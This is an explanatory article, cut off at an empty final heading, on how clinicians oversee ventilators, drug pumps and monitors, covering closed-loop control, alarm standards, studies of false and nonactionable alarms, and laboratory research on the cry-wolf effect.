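# Human oversight of life-critical medical equipment and the problem of alarm fatigue

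## Alarms, automatic control and the clinician's role

Hospitals keep some patients alive with ventilators that breathe for them, pumps that infuse drugs into a vein, and monitors that track heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Doctors and nurses remain responsible for what these machines do, but they can't watch every machine all the time, so they rely on alarms. When a measurement crosses a set limit (the alarm condition), the device produces a sound, a light or a message (the alarm signal). Somebody, usually a nurse, then has to notice the signal, judge what it means and treat the patient if necessary. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes nurses as the primary recipients of device alarms and the primary responders to them.

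Most alarms turn out to need no treatment, and staff who hear them all day may respond late or not at all. Late or missed responses attributed to this exposure are called alarm fatigue, although a slow response is easy to measure and its cause is hard to establish. Meanwhile, devices have taken over more of the work. Some adjust a drug dose or a ventilator setting without waiting for anyone, and some software predicts which patients will get worse.

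### One patient, three arrangements

An intensive care patient with a severe infection might be on a ventilator and a pump that infuses a vasopressor, a drug that maintains blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. A bedside physiologic monitor continuously measures and displays vital signs, including heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen. The nurse might also be caring for a second patient in another room when the first patient's blood pressure starts to fall.

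In the simplest arrangement, the device warns a person, who then acts. The monitor sounds an alarm, and the nurse comes to the bed, checks that the reading is real and raises the infusion rate. Until she does, the pump keeps running at the old rate. Engineers call treatment in which the clinician makes the dosing decisions "open loop", the term used in *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia*, a 2026 paper on drug dosing during surgery.

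Alternatively, software can read the blood pressure, compute a new infusion rate and display it for the nurse to accept or reject. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, a 2022 review of machines that give intravenous fluid, describes two versions of this. A decision-support system lacks a connection to the sensor, the pump or both, so a person has to type in the measurements or set the pump by hand. A provider-in-the-loop system can have every connection it needs, but is designed to hold each change until a clinician approves it. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation*, a 2020 review, describes an equivalent for ventilators, in which computerised treatment protocols suggest a new setting and the clinician has to be present to make the change.

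Removing the approval step from a fully connected system lets the device act while a person supervises. The hardware can stay the same. The nurse sets a target blood pressure, and the machine raises or lowers the infusion to stay near it. This machine is a closed-loop controller, a device that measures a body variable and adjusts treatment automatically. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists examples that would fit this patient well, including ventilators that change the oxygen concentration in response to blood oxygen and pumps that adjust a vasopressor in response to blood pressure.

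A single patient can be under all three arrangements at once, with a monitor that only warns about heart rhythm, a program that proposes fluids, and a ventilator that adjusts its own oxygen. The arrangements differ most in what happens when nobody responds. If a device only warns or proposes, the treatment stays the same and a problem such as falling blood pressure goes untreated. If the device acts, the treatment changes without anyone checking whether the change is right.

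### In the loop, on the loop and levels of automation

A person is *in the loop* when each action needs that person's decision, and *on the loop* when the device acts by itself while the person supervises and can intervene. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (2025) describes what the supervisor still does when the device stimulates nerves. A clinician sets the target, starting dose, limits and basic rules, and afterwards checks the device's logs and alerts. Between checks, the device changes the dose without the clinical team. The patient can also be the person in the loop, using a handheld programmer that works only within the range the clinician has allowed.

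Authors do not use the terms consistently. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a 2026 review, applies "human in the loop" to a whole scale, from advice through confirmation to highly autonomous controllers with an emergency override. Others call the autonomous end of that scale "on the loop". A claim that a vasopressor system "keeps a human in the loop" is therefore not very informative unless readers also know whether the pump waits for approval.

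*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes a general scheme for AI governance that matches the type of oversight to the level of risk: a human in the loop for medium and high risk, a human on the loop for low risk, and a "human in command" who keeps final authority over the system. Its medical example of on-the-loop supervision is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in drug trials. The scheme fits intensive care badly. A vasopressor controller is plainly high-risk, so a person would have to approve each action, yet part of the reason to build one is that doses may need changing faster than a person can manage. Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that human review can delay urgent medical decisions, which seems to weaken the rule that higher risk calls for such approval.

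Engineers have long used finer scales, called levels of automation. The idea goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Their ten levels run from human control to full computer control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the patient on the ventilator, an ordinary monitor automates the first stage and a little of the second, a proposing system adds the choice of a dose, and a closed-loop controller does all four. Parasuraman and colleagues also noted, as later studies of supervision often do, that automation changes what people do and does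 not merely replace it. The nurse who used to adjust the drug now has the different job of watching a machine adjust it.

In medicine, FDA uses "level of automation" to mean how far the user takes part in a particular decision. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes that US doctors use to report their services, grades autonomous AI by what the physician must do. Under AMA's *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, a Level I system offers options that a clinician must act to implement. A Level II system starts the process but gives an alert or an opportunity to override. A Level III system starts treatment, which goes ahead unless a clinician takes the initiative to contest it.

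Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that scales like these run along a single line from human control to computer control, which implies that any gain in automation brings an equal loss of human control. He proposes two separate dimensions and argues that good design can score high on both. The objection is persuasive at the bedside. A nurse has a good deal of control over a vasopressor controller that displays its recent doses, lets her change the target and hands over control at the press of a button, but very little over an equally automatic one without those features. Shneiderman makes an exception for pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which must act too fast for anyone to intervene. He argues that these must rely instead on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring across many users.

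### Valid alarms and actionable alarms

Whatever the level of automation, nurses need to know which alarms deserve attention, and the everyday terms for sorting them are inadequate. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) give the clearest classification in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. They mounted up to six cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital in Philadelphia and recorded 210 hours of care, involving 36 nurses and 5,070 alarms. Half of the 40 recording sessions took place in intensive care, with children who needed a ventilator, drugs to support circulation, or both.

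A *valid* alarm correctly identifies the patient's physiologic state. An *actionable* alarm is a valid alarm about the patient's condition that meets one of three tests: it led to treatment, it led to a consultation with another clinician at the bedside, or it should have led to one of these but the staff missed or misread it. Every other alarm is *nonactionable*. The category takes in invalid alarms, alarms about the equipment, and correct alarms of no clinical consequence, which the literature often calls nuisance alarms. For the patient on the ventilator, the sorting works like this:

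| Event | Valid? | Actionable? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient moves, the finger sensor loses the pulse and the monitor reports low oxygen | No | No |
| An electrode comes off the chest and the monitor reports a fault | Equipment alarm | No, although someone has to reattach it |
| Heart rate passes its limit while the nurse turns the patient, then settles | Yes | No |
| Blood pressure falls below its limit and the nurse raises the infusion | Yes | Yes |
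| Blood pressure falls in the same way and nobody notices | Yes | Yes |

The last row is included because a unit could improve its figures by ignoring more alarms if only those that drew a response counted as actionable.

Bonafide and colleagues avoided the terms "true" and "false" because other studies use them in different senses, which can mislead readers. Of the 194 heart-rate alarms they recorded in intensive care, 95.4% were valid but only 1.0% were actionable. Few of these alarms would count as false if the word meant that the reading was wrong, but nearly all would if it meant that nobody needed to act. The term is more useful in the narrow sense of an alarm that misstates the patient's condition. Better sensors can reduce the number of such alarms, but they do much less about correct alarms that tell nurses something they already know.

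Actionability is also judged after the event. Research assistants made a first assessment from the video, a physician reviewed it, and another reviewer settled the 54 of 4,674 alarms that remained in doubt. Agreement was high, but the reviewers could see what happened after each alarm, which a nurse hearing it from the corridor cannot do.

### Why alarms and oversight are one problem

Clinicians supervising a patient are often away from the bedside, where they have to rely on the alarm because they can't see the patient's colour, the monitor or the pump. Bonafide and colleagues counted 2,130 potentially critical alarms, the types that call for a prompt check on whether the patient's life is at risk. No clinician was in the room for 1,185 of them, including about a third of those in intensive care and about three quarters of those on the general ward. The median wait for a nurse to enter or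 look in was 3.3 minutes in intensive care. These are daytime figures from one hospital, and the researchers preferred to approach nurses whose patients had many alarms, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. But nurses with several patients are unlikely to be at the right bed most of the time.

For most clinical alarms in the study, a nurse away from the bedside received a text message with the room number and the word "monitor". She could not tell from it whether the patient's blood pressure had collapsed or a sensor had slipped.

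Automatic control makes this dependence stronger. FDA warns manufacturers that the user's role can change from active to passive, and that passive users may lose track of both the patient and the device. A nurse who adjusts the vasopressor herself learns how the patient is doing each time, but she has fewer reasons to look once a controller takes over. *Enhanced SynPID* counts it as a benefit of closed-loop anaesthesia that one anaesthetist could supervise several operations from a control room. That anaesthetist would depend almost entirely on screens and alarms.

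The controller can also keep the blood pressure alarm from sounding. If the patient's infection worsens and the blood vessels relax, the controller raises the vasopressor dose and keeps the blood pressure on target. The drop in pressure that would have set off the alarm never happens, and the rising dose is the only sign that the patient is deteriorating. FDA describes this hazard and recommends that the device show current and past doses, with alarms where necessary, and identify when delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected. Alarm limits chosen for a patient under manual treatment may therefore be wrong for the same patient under automatic treatment.

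### What "AI" covers

Much of this equipment uses no machine learning. FDA distinguishes controllers by whether engineers design them from a mathematical model of the body's response, from a table of rules drawn from clinical guidelines, or by machine learning, where software derives its behaviour from data. The PID controller, a common choice from classical engineering, bases its output on the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Machine learning is used mainly in software that predicts deterioration or filters out doubtful alarms. In anaesthesia, for example, *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning*, from 2025, summarises five studies in its main table. Four were done in simulation, and the fifth, which involved real patients, aimed to predict a reading for depth of anaesthesia.

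Many authors nonetheless call all of this AI. The AMA's taxonomy includes expert systems and "algorithm-based services" alongside machine learning. Rokach (2026) does the same in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 analysis that found 8,532 AI-related trials in the main US register of clinical trials. He classed 184 of them, about 2%, as semi-autonomous or closed-loop, meaning the system could change a treatment without a person having to review each decision. Between 125 and 130 of the 184 concern blood glucose, mostly automatic insulin delivery for diabetes. About 10 concern anaesthesia and sedation, 10 breathing and oxygen, 8 nerve or brain stimulation, and 6 blood pressure. Rokach attributes the clustering to a stable signal that a controller can follow, and for glucose also to decades of control engineering and an established route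 to FDA approval.

These counts are rough because language models assigned the labels from free-text descriptions. A second label in the same dataset, for the maturity of the technology, marked only 6 trials as semi-autonomous. Rokach attributes the discrepancy to inconsistent labelling and considers 184 more reliable. The ranking of specialties is also odd, with ear, nose and throat medicine far ahead of cancer. But the trials are so concentrated in glucose that moderate labelling errors would not change the pattern.

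The most ambitious trial on the list tests reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its own dosing policy in response to results. The program controls an anaesthetic during surgical abortion with no anaesthetist involved in individual doses, while experienced anaesthetists dose the comparison group. For the patient with the ventilator and the vasopressor, the list has only about 16 trials on breathing and blood pressure together, some of them in premature infants.

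## How a bedside alarm is produced and why most need no action

The patient on the ventilator and the vasopressor also wears a pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates how much of the haemoglobin in the blood is carrying oxygen. Suppose mucus blocks part of the airway and the reading starts to fall. Before a nurse in another room hears an alarm, the sensor has to detect the fall, and the monitor has to filter the signal, compare the reading with a limit and wait for a set delay. The alarm then usually has to travel over a network. Any of these steps can slow the alarm or introduce an error.

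The main international rules for these steps are in IEC 60601-1-8, the alarm standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets safety standards for electrical equipment. The current version, *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC, 2020), is edition 2.2, which combines the second edition of 2006 with amendments from 2012 and 2020. Manufacturers do not have to comply but are usually keen to show that they do, according to *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* (Edworthy, Talbot and Martin, 2025). IEC plans to include the alarm rules in the fourth edition of its general standard for medical equipment. *The IEC 60601 Family of Standards and the 4th Edition* (In Compliance Magazine) gives late 2028 as the date for the first nearly complete draft for a vote, so edition 2.2 will probably apply for some years.

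### From the fingertip to the nurse

The clip shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin absorbs the two differently depending on whether it carries oxygen, and the monitor calculates the oxygen level from the part of the signal that pulses with the heartbeat. This part is small, so hand movement can obscure it, and cold fingers can weaken it further. Monitors average the readings over several seconds to steady the number on the screen, but this also makes the number lag behind the patient's actual oxygen level.

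The monitor compares this number with a limit. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) report in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* that the default lower limit was 90% in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The IEC does not set this figure. Its alarm standard does not specify whether a device needs alarms, what should trigger them or how urgent each one is. Manufacturers, hospitals and the committees that write standards for particular devices make these choices.

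The IEC defines an alarm condition as a state of the alarm system rather than of the patient, so one can exist when the patient is well and be absent when the patient is in danger.

The monitor then needs time to establish that there is an alarm condition, and more time to produce the signal. Some of this delay is deliberate. *A.1 General guidance*, part of the annex that explains the standard, recommends a delay to check that the condition lasts. With such a delay, the monitor does not sound an alarm if the patient coughs and the reading dips to 89% for a few seconds.

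If the longest possible delays add up to more than 10 seconds, the manufacturer must publish statistics on them in the instructions for use. Forum user manlongcheung quotes this clause and asks whether wording like "less than 30 seconds" would satisfy it, because a mean and standard deviation may be hard to establish for every setting. A nurse reading this would not know whether the alarm usually comes after 5 seconds or after 25.

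The alarm also has one of three priorities, which the IEC standard defines by how the nurse should respond. She should interrupt her current work for a high-priority alarm, rearrange it for a medium-priority one, and take a low-priority one into account when planning what to do next. In the annex, *Subclause 6.1.2* links priority to how soon harm would follow. Extreme lack of oxygen can injure or kill within seconds to several minutes, so it calls for an immediate response. Mild lack of oxygen takes at least several minutes to do harm and calls for a prompt response. An oxygen saturation of 60% should therefore sound a different alarm from one of 88%. The annex advises manufacturers to choose the lowest priority that the risk allows and to reserve high priority for the few conditions that need a response within a couple of minutes.

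At UCSF, the default signal for oxygen below the limit was a single beep, labeled an "advisory" on the monitors. But the IEC now uses "advisory" for a notice that is not an alarm, such as a reminder to bathe the patient.

Next, the alarm has to reach the nurse in the other room, through a central station or a phone. IEC distinguishes two kinds of network for this. In a *distributed alarm system*, each piece of equipment has to confirm that the alarm reached the next one or raise a technical alarm about the failure. A *distributed information system* passes alarms on without guaranteeing delivery, and IEC intends it only for people who already know about the alarm from another source. A quiet phone is therefore fairly good evidence that there is no alarm if it is on a distributed alarm system, but no evidence if it is on a distributed information system, even though the phone's screen could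 look identical on both.

According to *A.1 General guidance*, an alarm signal should help the recipient find the patient, judge the urgency and identify the cause. The text messages in the Philadelphia study by Bonafide and colleagues, which gave a room number and the word "monitor", helped only with finding the patient.

Relaying an alarm adds a delay. Under *Subclause 6.4.2*, knowing this delay is necessary for safety whenever staff depend on remote alarms for treatment decisions. A commenter writing in Hebrew on one annotated copy objects that busy staff can't be counted on to learn and remember the delays, so manufacturers have to shorten them. The reply is that some routes, such as a mobile phone network, have a built-in delay, so users need to know about it but cannot insist that it be zero. The commenter seems right about how nurses work, but hospitals that relay alarms by phone still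 cannot eliminate the delay.

Some networks also let the nurse accept or reject responsibility for an alarm. If she rejects it, the system can send the alarm to a colleague or someone more senior. If she does neither within a set time, the system marks responsibility as undefined, which shows that nobody has responded. Accepting responsibility shows only that someone pressed a button, not that anyone has cleared the patient's blocked airway.

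At the bedside, the nurse can acknowledge the alarm, which stops the sound until the condition ends or a timer runs out. Acknowledgement affects only the alarms active at that moment, so a new problem will still trigger a sound. The IEC requires at least one way to stop the signals because continuous alarms interfere with other tasks and make a new alarm harder to notice (*Subclause 6.8.1*).

### Sounds that nurses can tell apart

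The 2006 and 2012 versions of the standard gave each of eight kinds of problem its own five-note melody, so that a nurse in the corridor could tell what was wrong before reaching the bed. The melodies were hard to learn. Edworthy and colleagues found this unsurprising because all eight had the same rhythm and octave range, and practically the same tone. Devices tended to use one general melody for everything. In 2023 and 2024, Liu and colleagues interviewed 20 nurses and nurse managers at a Beijing hospital, whose complaints included indistinguishable sounds.

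The 2020 amendment introduced *auditory icons*, which imitate real sounds. *Evaluation of the Characteristics and Machine Learning-Based Identification Accuracy* describes how a "lub-dup" heartbeat replaced a melody like a trumpet call for heart problems. The oxygen icon is a series of bubbling pulses, the ventilation icon is a person breathing in and out, and the power failure icon is a power saw failing to start. A second sound, the *auditory pointer*, goes with the icon to attract attention, convey the alarm's priority and help people locate the device.

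Edworthy and colleagues tested three of the icons online with 83 volunteers, who had an average age of 20 and were recruited through the University of Plymouth. Some volunteers heard the icons, and the rest heard three variants of the old general melody. After hearing each of their three alarms three times, they watched letters appear on a screen and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one two places earlier. Alarms interrupted this task over three scenarios of about four minutes each, and the volunteers had to click on a box to show which alarm they had heard.

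The icon groups correctly identified an average of 10.5 and 10.9 alarms, compared with 9.5 and 9.7 for the melody groups. The only scenario described in full contains 12 alarms. Participants responded in about 2.9 seconds on average with icons and 3.4 to 3.8 seconds with melodies. Scores on the letter task did not differ significantly between the two types of sound.

This is decent evidence that people can tell the icons apart more easily, but much weaker evidence about hospitals. The volunteers were not clinicians, they wore headphones or sat at their own computers, and they had learned the sounds minutes earlier. Two of the melodies differed only in their last two notes, which made the melodies easy to improve on. The gain of less than a second is also small compared with the minutes that patients in the Philadelphia study waited for a nurse. Edworthy declares that she led the project that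 produced the new sounds and has been a consultant to Masimo, which makes monitors.

In half of the study's conditions, volunteers learned the sounds only as "first", "second" and "third", with no mention of breathing or oxygen. They did about as well as those who learned the medical meanings. This suggests the icons worked here mainly because they differ so much from one another, a reason Edworthy and colleagues also give. It casts some doubt on the usual explanation, that the icons succeed because they resemble the problem they stand for.

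Under the 2020 amendment to the standard, a device needs at least one set of sounds that meets any of three tests. The set can follow the new design with icons and pointers, use another technology such as a synthesised voice if the manufacturer has validated it, or meet technical rules for pulses and bursts of tone. A manufacturer can therefore keep using tones and still comply, so Edworthy and colleagues overstate the rule when they write that the standard now requires icons. The option to keep tones may partly explain the slow uptake of icons. Edworthy and colleagues also blame users' expectations of what an alarm should sound like.

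Speech can do even better than icons in tests. The standards committees decided against it partly because a global standard would have had to choose a language, probably English, and partly because patients and visitors would understand every alarm. *Re-Sounding Alarms*, a 2020 review, also lists shielding patients from the message as an advantage of tones. *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy*, from 2025, argues for improving the pointer because intuitive icons are hard to design.

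Edworthy and colleagues also believe that the new sounds remove many of the problems behind alarm fatigue. Their experiment could not show this, because every alarm in it required a response. A nurse who hears the bubbling sound knows that the alarm is about oxygen, but not whether the patient is short of oxygen or has moved a finger.

### Why rare events produce mostly needless alarms

Even a good detector gives mostly wrong alarms when the event it looks for is rare. Three numbers determine the positive predictive value, here the share of alarms that are right. Sensitivity is the share of real events that set off the alarm. Specificity is the share of event-free checks in which the monitor correctly stays quiet. Prevalence is the share of all checks in which the event is present. The formula is:

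Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a monitor checks a patient 10,000 times for dangerously low oxygen, and the patient's oxygen is dangerously low in 1% of the checks. With a sensitivity of 95%, the alarm sounds in 95 of those 100 checks. With a specificity of 90%, it also sounds in 990 of the 9,900 checks in which the patient is fine. Only 95 of the 1,085 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

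Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly change the share of correct alarms, which would still be only 9.2%. Raising the specificity to 99% instead would cut the wrong alarms from 990 to 99 and lift the share to 49%. Lower prevalence reduces the share. If the event became ten times rarer and the detector stayed the same, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct. A hospital that gets better at preventing low oxygen therefore makes its oxygen alarms less trustworthy, even if the monitors stay the same.

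The calculation covers only alarms that misstate the patient's condition. Many correct alarms need no action either, so the share that does need action is lower still. How much lower depends on how "actionable" is defined. IEC calls an alarm condition clinically actionable if a panel of experts would agree that someone has to act, within the time its priority implies, to prevent harm. Checking on the patient or correcting a badly chosen limit counts as acting. Bonafide and colleagues counted an alarm as actionable only if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. If a nurse rightly hurries to check a low oxygen reading and finds the patient recovering, the alarm could be actionable under IEC's definition but not under theirs. This makes percentages of "nonactionable" alarms from different studies hard to compare.

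Each additional limit on the monitor is another one that the patient can cross. If a stable patient has a probability *p* of crossing any one limit in an hour, and the limits are independent, the probability of crossing at least one of *n* limits is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each limit has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm in a given hour, the chance of at least one alarm in that hour is 23% with 5 limits, 40% with 10 and 64% with 20. With 20 limits, the patient will therefore set off an alarm in most hours, even if each limit is reasonable on its own.

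Limits on a real monitor are not independent. The UCSF monitors could take the heart rate from the electrocardiogram (ECG), the oximeter or a pressure line in an artery, and apply a limit to each, so a racing heart could set off several alarms at once. The standard's annex lists this among the common kinds of nuisance alarm. Because related alarms come in bursts, the patient has more hours without an alarm than the formula predicts. But twenty limits, each with a 5% chance of being crossed in an hour, produce one crossing an hour on average whether or not they are related.

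### What the UCSF study counted

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm from 77 intensive care beds in March 2013. They included all 461 patients, because the university's research committee waived consent. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms: 1,154,201 about heart rhythm, 612,927 about vital signs outside their limits and 791,632 about technical problems.

About 85% of these were silent messages on a screen. The 381,560 audible alarms come to 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes, not counting alarms from ventilators, pumps and other nurses' patients. Drew and colleagues argue that the silent messages matter too, since nurses see them and have to decide whether to respond. But most people who read that a hospital had 2.5 million alarms in a month would not think of silent messages.

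Four nurse researchers then used the stored ECG and other signals to judge whether alarms were true or false. They reviewed six types of rhythm alarm that the hospital considered important enough to sound aloud. When two of them separately rated a sample of 300 alarms, they agreed 95% of the time.

| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm that pumps no blood) | 158 | 32.3% |
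| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Pause (3 seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (moderate rate, from the lower chambers) | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 96.7% |
| All six | 12,671 | 88.8% |

The overall false-alarm rate of 88.8% applies only to these 12,671 alarms, which are about 1% of the rhythm alarms and 3% of the audible ones. Nobody judged the rest, including all of the oxygen alarms. One patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671, which raised the overall rate, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

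The monitor often had a usable signal and failed to use it. The researchers rated the signal as poor in only 9.3% of the false alarms, so loose electrodes and noise were not the main cause. Each patient had seven ECG leads, which record the heart's electrical activity from different angles. Among the false asystole alarms that the researchers checked for visible heartbeats, 91% had them in at least one lead. The patient with 5,725 alarms had weak signals in the six limb leads and an adequate one in the chest lead. Ordinary movement could also look like a dangerous rhythm in most leads at once. In one example, probably from a right-handed patient brushing their teeth, six leads appeared to show ventricular tachycardia and the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. The bedside screen normally displayed only two leads, and the seventh was not one of them.

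Other alarms were correct but of little use. The largest group, with 854,901 alarms, was for premature ventricular contractions, or extra heartbeats. Hospitals began monitoring these in the late 1960s, when doctors thought the extra beats led to lethal rhythms and treated them with drugs. A 1989 trial linked the drugs to more deaths than a placebo, and doctors stopped treating the extra beats. Monitors kept reporting them, though silently at UCSF.

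Limits that did not suit the patient added many more alarms. One patient had atrial fibrillation, a persistent irregular rhythm, with a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute. The default upper limit was 130, and nobody had changed the patient's settings. Over six days, the monitor produced 15,296 alarms about the rhythm, which the staff already knew about, and 15,433 about the rate, a total of 211 an hour.

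Brief events are harder to dismiss. After excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Only 12 of the episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment in hospital. The other 93% arguably needed no treatment. But all 12 longer episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died, three of them with do-not-resuscitate orders. Setting monitors to wait 30 seconds before sounding would have delayed the alarm for each of these 12 episodes, and the researchers consider that delay too extreme.

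The study is limited to one hospital and one make of monitor. The manufacturer, GE Healthcare, paid for it but had no role in collecting or analysing the data. The problem is unlikely to be unique to GE monitors, because another research database, from patients on Philips monitors, had an even higher share of false asystole alarms, at 90.7%.

Alarm counts vary more than error rates do. The same database had 48 alarms per bed per day, about a quarter of the audible load at UCSF. Drew and colleagues think this is because it included only patients with an arterial pressure line, who are more often sedated and move less. In 2026, Liu and colleagues cited earlier figures of about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, and up to 1,503, but did not count alarms themselves. Much of the gap could come from what each study counts. With silent messages included, UCSF had about 1,250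 alarms per occupied bed per day. The Philadelphia recordings work out to 24 alarms an hour, or about 580 a day, though that sample favoured patients with many alarms. Daily alarm figures are hard to interpret without knowing which types of alarm and which devices were counted, and whether the alarms were audible.

### Alarms that reach nobody

A patient can also deteriorate without anyone getting an alarm. The simplest case is a missed event, where the monitor does not detect the problem or the alarm limit is too lax to catch it. The annex to the standard treats both missed events and false alarms as hazards, and manufacturers usually have to accept more of one to reduce the other.

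The UCSF monitors displayed a silent message when the ECG signal was noisy. If the noise continued, they suspended detection of all abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones, and sounded a continuous tone like a foghorn. This tone is an equipment alarm, which Bonafide and colleagues classify as nonactionable, but a nurse who ignored it for that reason would leave the patient with no rhythm monitoring.

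An alarm may be silent because staff disabled it. *A.1 General guidance* gives the large number of false and unhelpful alarms as the main reason people disable alarm signals. Some switch the alarm off, and others set the limit so far out that no patient is likely to reach it. Drew and colleagues note that the FDA and a US association for medical instrumentation have warned of deaths after staff silenced monitor alarms. The 2020 amendment allows a device whose alarm is off or paused to stop processing the signal that would trigger it. IEC acknowledges that the log then cannot record the alarm condition. Investigators who find no low-oxygen alarm in the log therefore cannot conclude that the patient's oxygen level was normal.

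An alarm can also sound and go unheard. *Capturing the attentional response to clinical auditory alarms* describes masking, in which a noise or another alarm with similar frequencies covers the sound. IEC's rules for tone alarms reduce this risk by requiring at least four frequency peaks between 150 and 4,000 hertz, since a single noise is less likely to cover all of them. The rules help little when a door is closed or the nurse is at the far end of the ward, so hospitals relay alarms to phones. If the phone's network doesn't confirm delivery, the nurse won't know when a message is lost.

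An alarm that nobody heard is difficult to distinguish from one that people heard and dismissed. In a case that became public in 2010, a patient at a well-known US medical centre had several low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that investigated, took this as a sign of alarm fatigue and concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. That may well be right, but the staff would also have no memory of the alarms if the sound had never reached them.

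## How alarm load affects clinicians' responses

A nurse who hears an alarm and does not go to the bed may have stopped believing the monitor, the "cry wolf" effect that most people mean by alarm fatigue. She may instead trust the monitor but be busy with another patient, or she may have learned over the past hour that this patient's finger sensor slips whenever he moves. Response times alone do not distinguish these cases. Reducing false alarms could restore lost trust, but it would help less if a nurse is short of time, and a nurse who judges alarms correctly may not need help.

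### Laboratory tests of the cry-wolf effect

For *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted 138 undergraduates with aircraft cockpit alarms during a demanding task. 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all the alarms or to none.

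Probability matching is a poor strategy if the aim is to be right as often as possible. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. Someone who ignores all 100 makes the right decision 75 times. Someone who matches probabilities by responding to 25 at random is right only about 63 times, and still catches only about 6 of the 25 real events.

At a bedside, though, a missed emergency costs far more than a wasted walk. If *F* is the cost of a needless response and *M* is the cost of ignoring a true alarm, responding is worthwhile whenever:

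Positive predictive value > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If 1% of alarms need action, a nurse should respond to every alarm as long as a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a needless trip. This is plausible when a miss could mean a death, but each needless trip does more harm as the alarm load grows. At UCSF, a nurse with two patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes. If each response took two minutes, alarms would fill half her working time and her patients would lose other care. Beyond some number of alarms, she has to ignore a few, whether or not she trusts them.

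*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes another experiment from 1995, in which Getty and colleagues measured how quickly people responded to alarms. People responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were correct, but clearly slowed down at 25%, the lowest share tested.

In four experiments with 256 people, Manzey and colleagues varied the share of correct alarms from 10% to 90%. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, working out orders for chemicals while an alarm system inspected about six containers of the finished product each minute. A red light meant that the system had judged a container faulty. The researchers changed only how often real faults occurred, and the system was equally good at detecting faults throughout.

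In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was correct. They responded to nearly all alarms when 70% or more were correct, but when only 10% were correct, they responded to about 16% by the second half of the session. Individual responses varied widely. Among the 35 participants for whom half or fewer of the alarms were correct, 16 ignored at least 90% of all alarms, 16 responded to only some, and 3 responded to nearly all. As a group, these 35 completed more orders than participants with more reliable alarms, so ignoring alarms freed time for the other task.

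In the second experiment, participants could check the container's true state, which took about eight seconds and kept them from working on their orders. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, participants checked most of them, and nobody ignored nine in ten. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference, but adding a third task brought the effect back. Participants then ignored most alarms when 90% were false.

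This is probably the most useful laboratory result for hospitals, as it suggests that people will check even very unreliable alarms if checking is quick and they have time. Nurses can check an alarm by going to look, but that takes much longer than eight seconds, and they usually have more than two other things to do. The experiments were also much simpler than work on a ward. The participants were students, responding took a few clicks, and the payment scheme penalised a miss no more than a needless response.

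Manzey and colleagues conclude that a person in the loop is not really needed when more than half of a system's alarms are correct and nobody can check them, because people will respond to nearly all of them. Where most alarms are false but a miss would be disastrous, they would give operators a binding order to respond every time, as airline pilots do with collision warnings. Bedside alarms are rarely correct often enough to justify removing the person. In the Philadelphia intensive care unit, half of the exhaled carbon dioxide alarms needed action, and the share was lower for every other type. Clinicians' shortage of time would make a binding order hard to follow.

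### Trusting an alarm and trusting its silence

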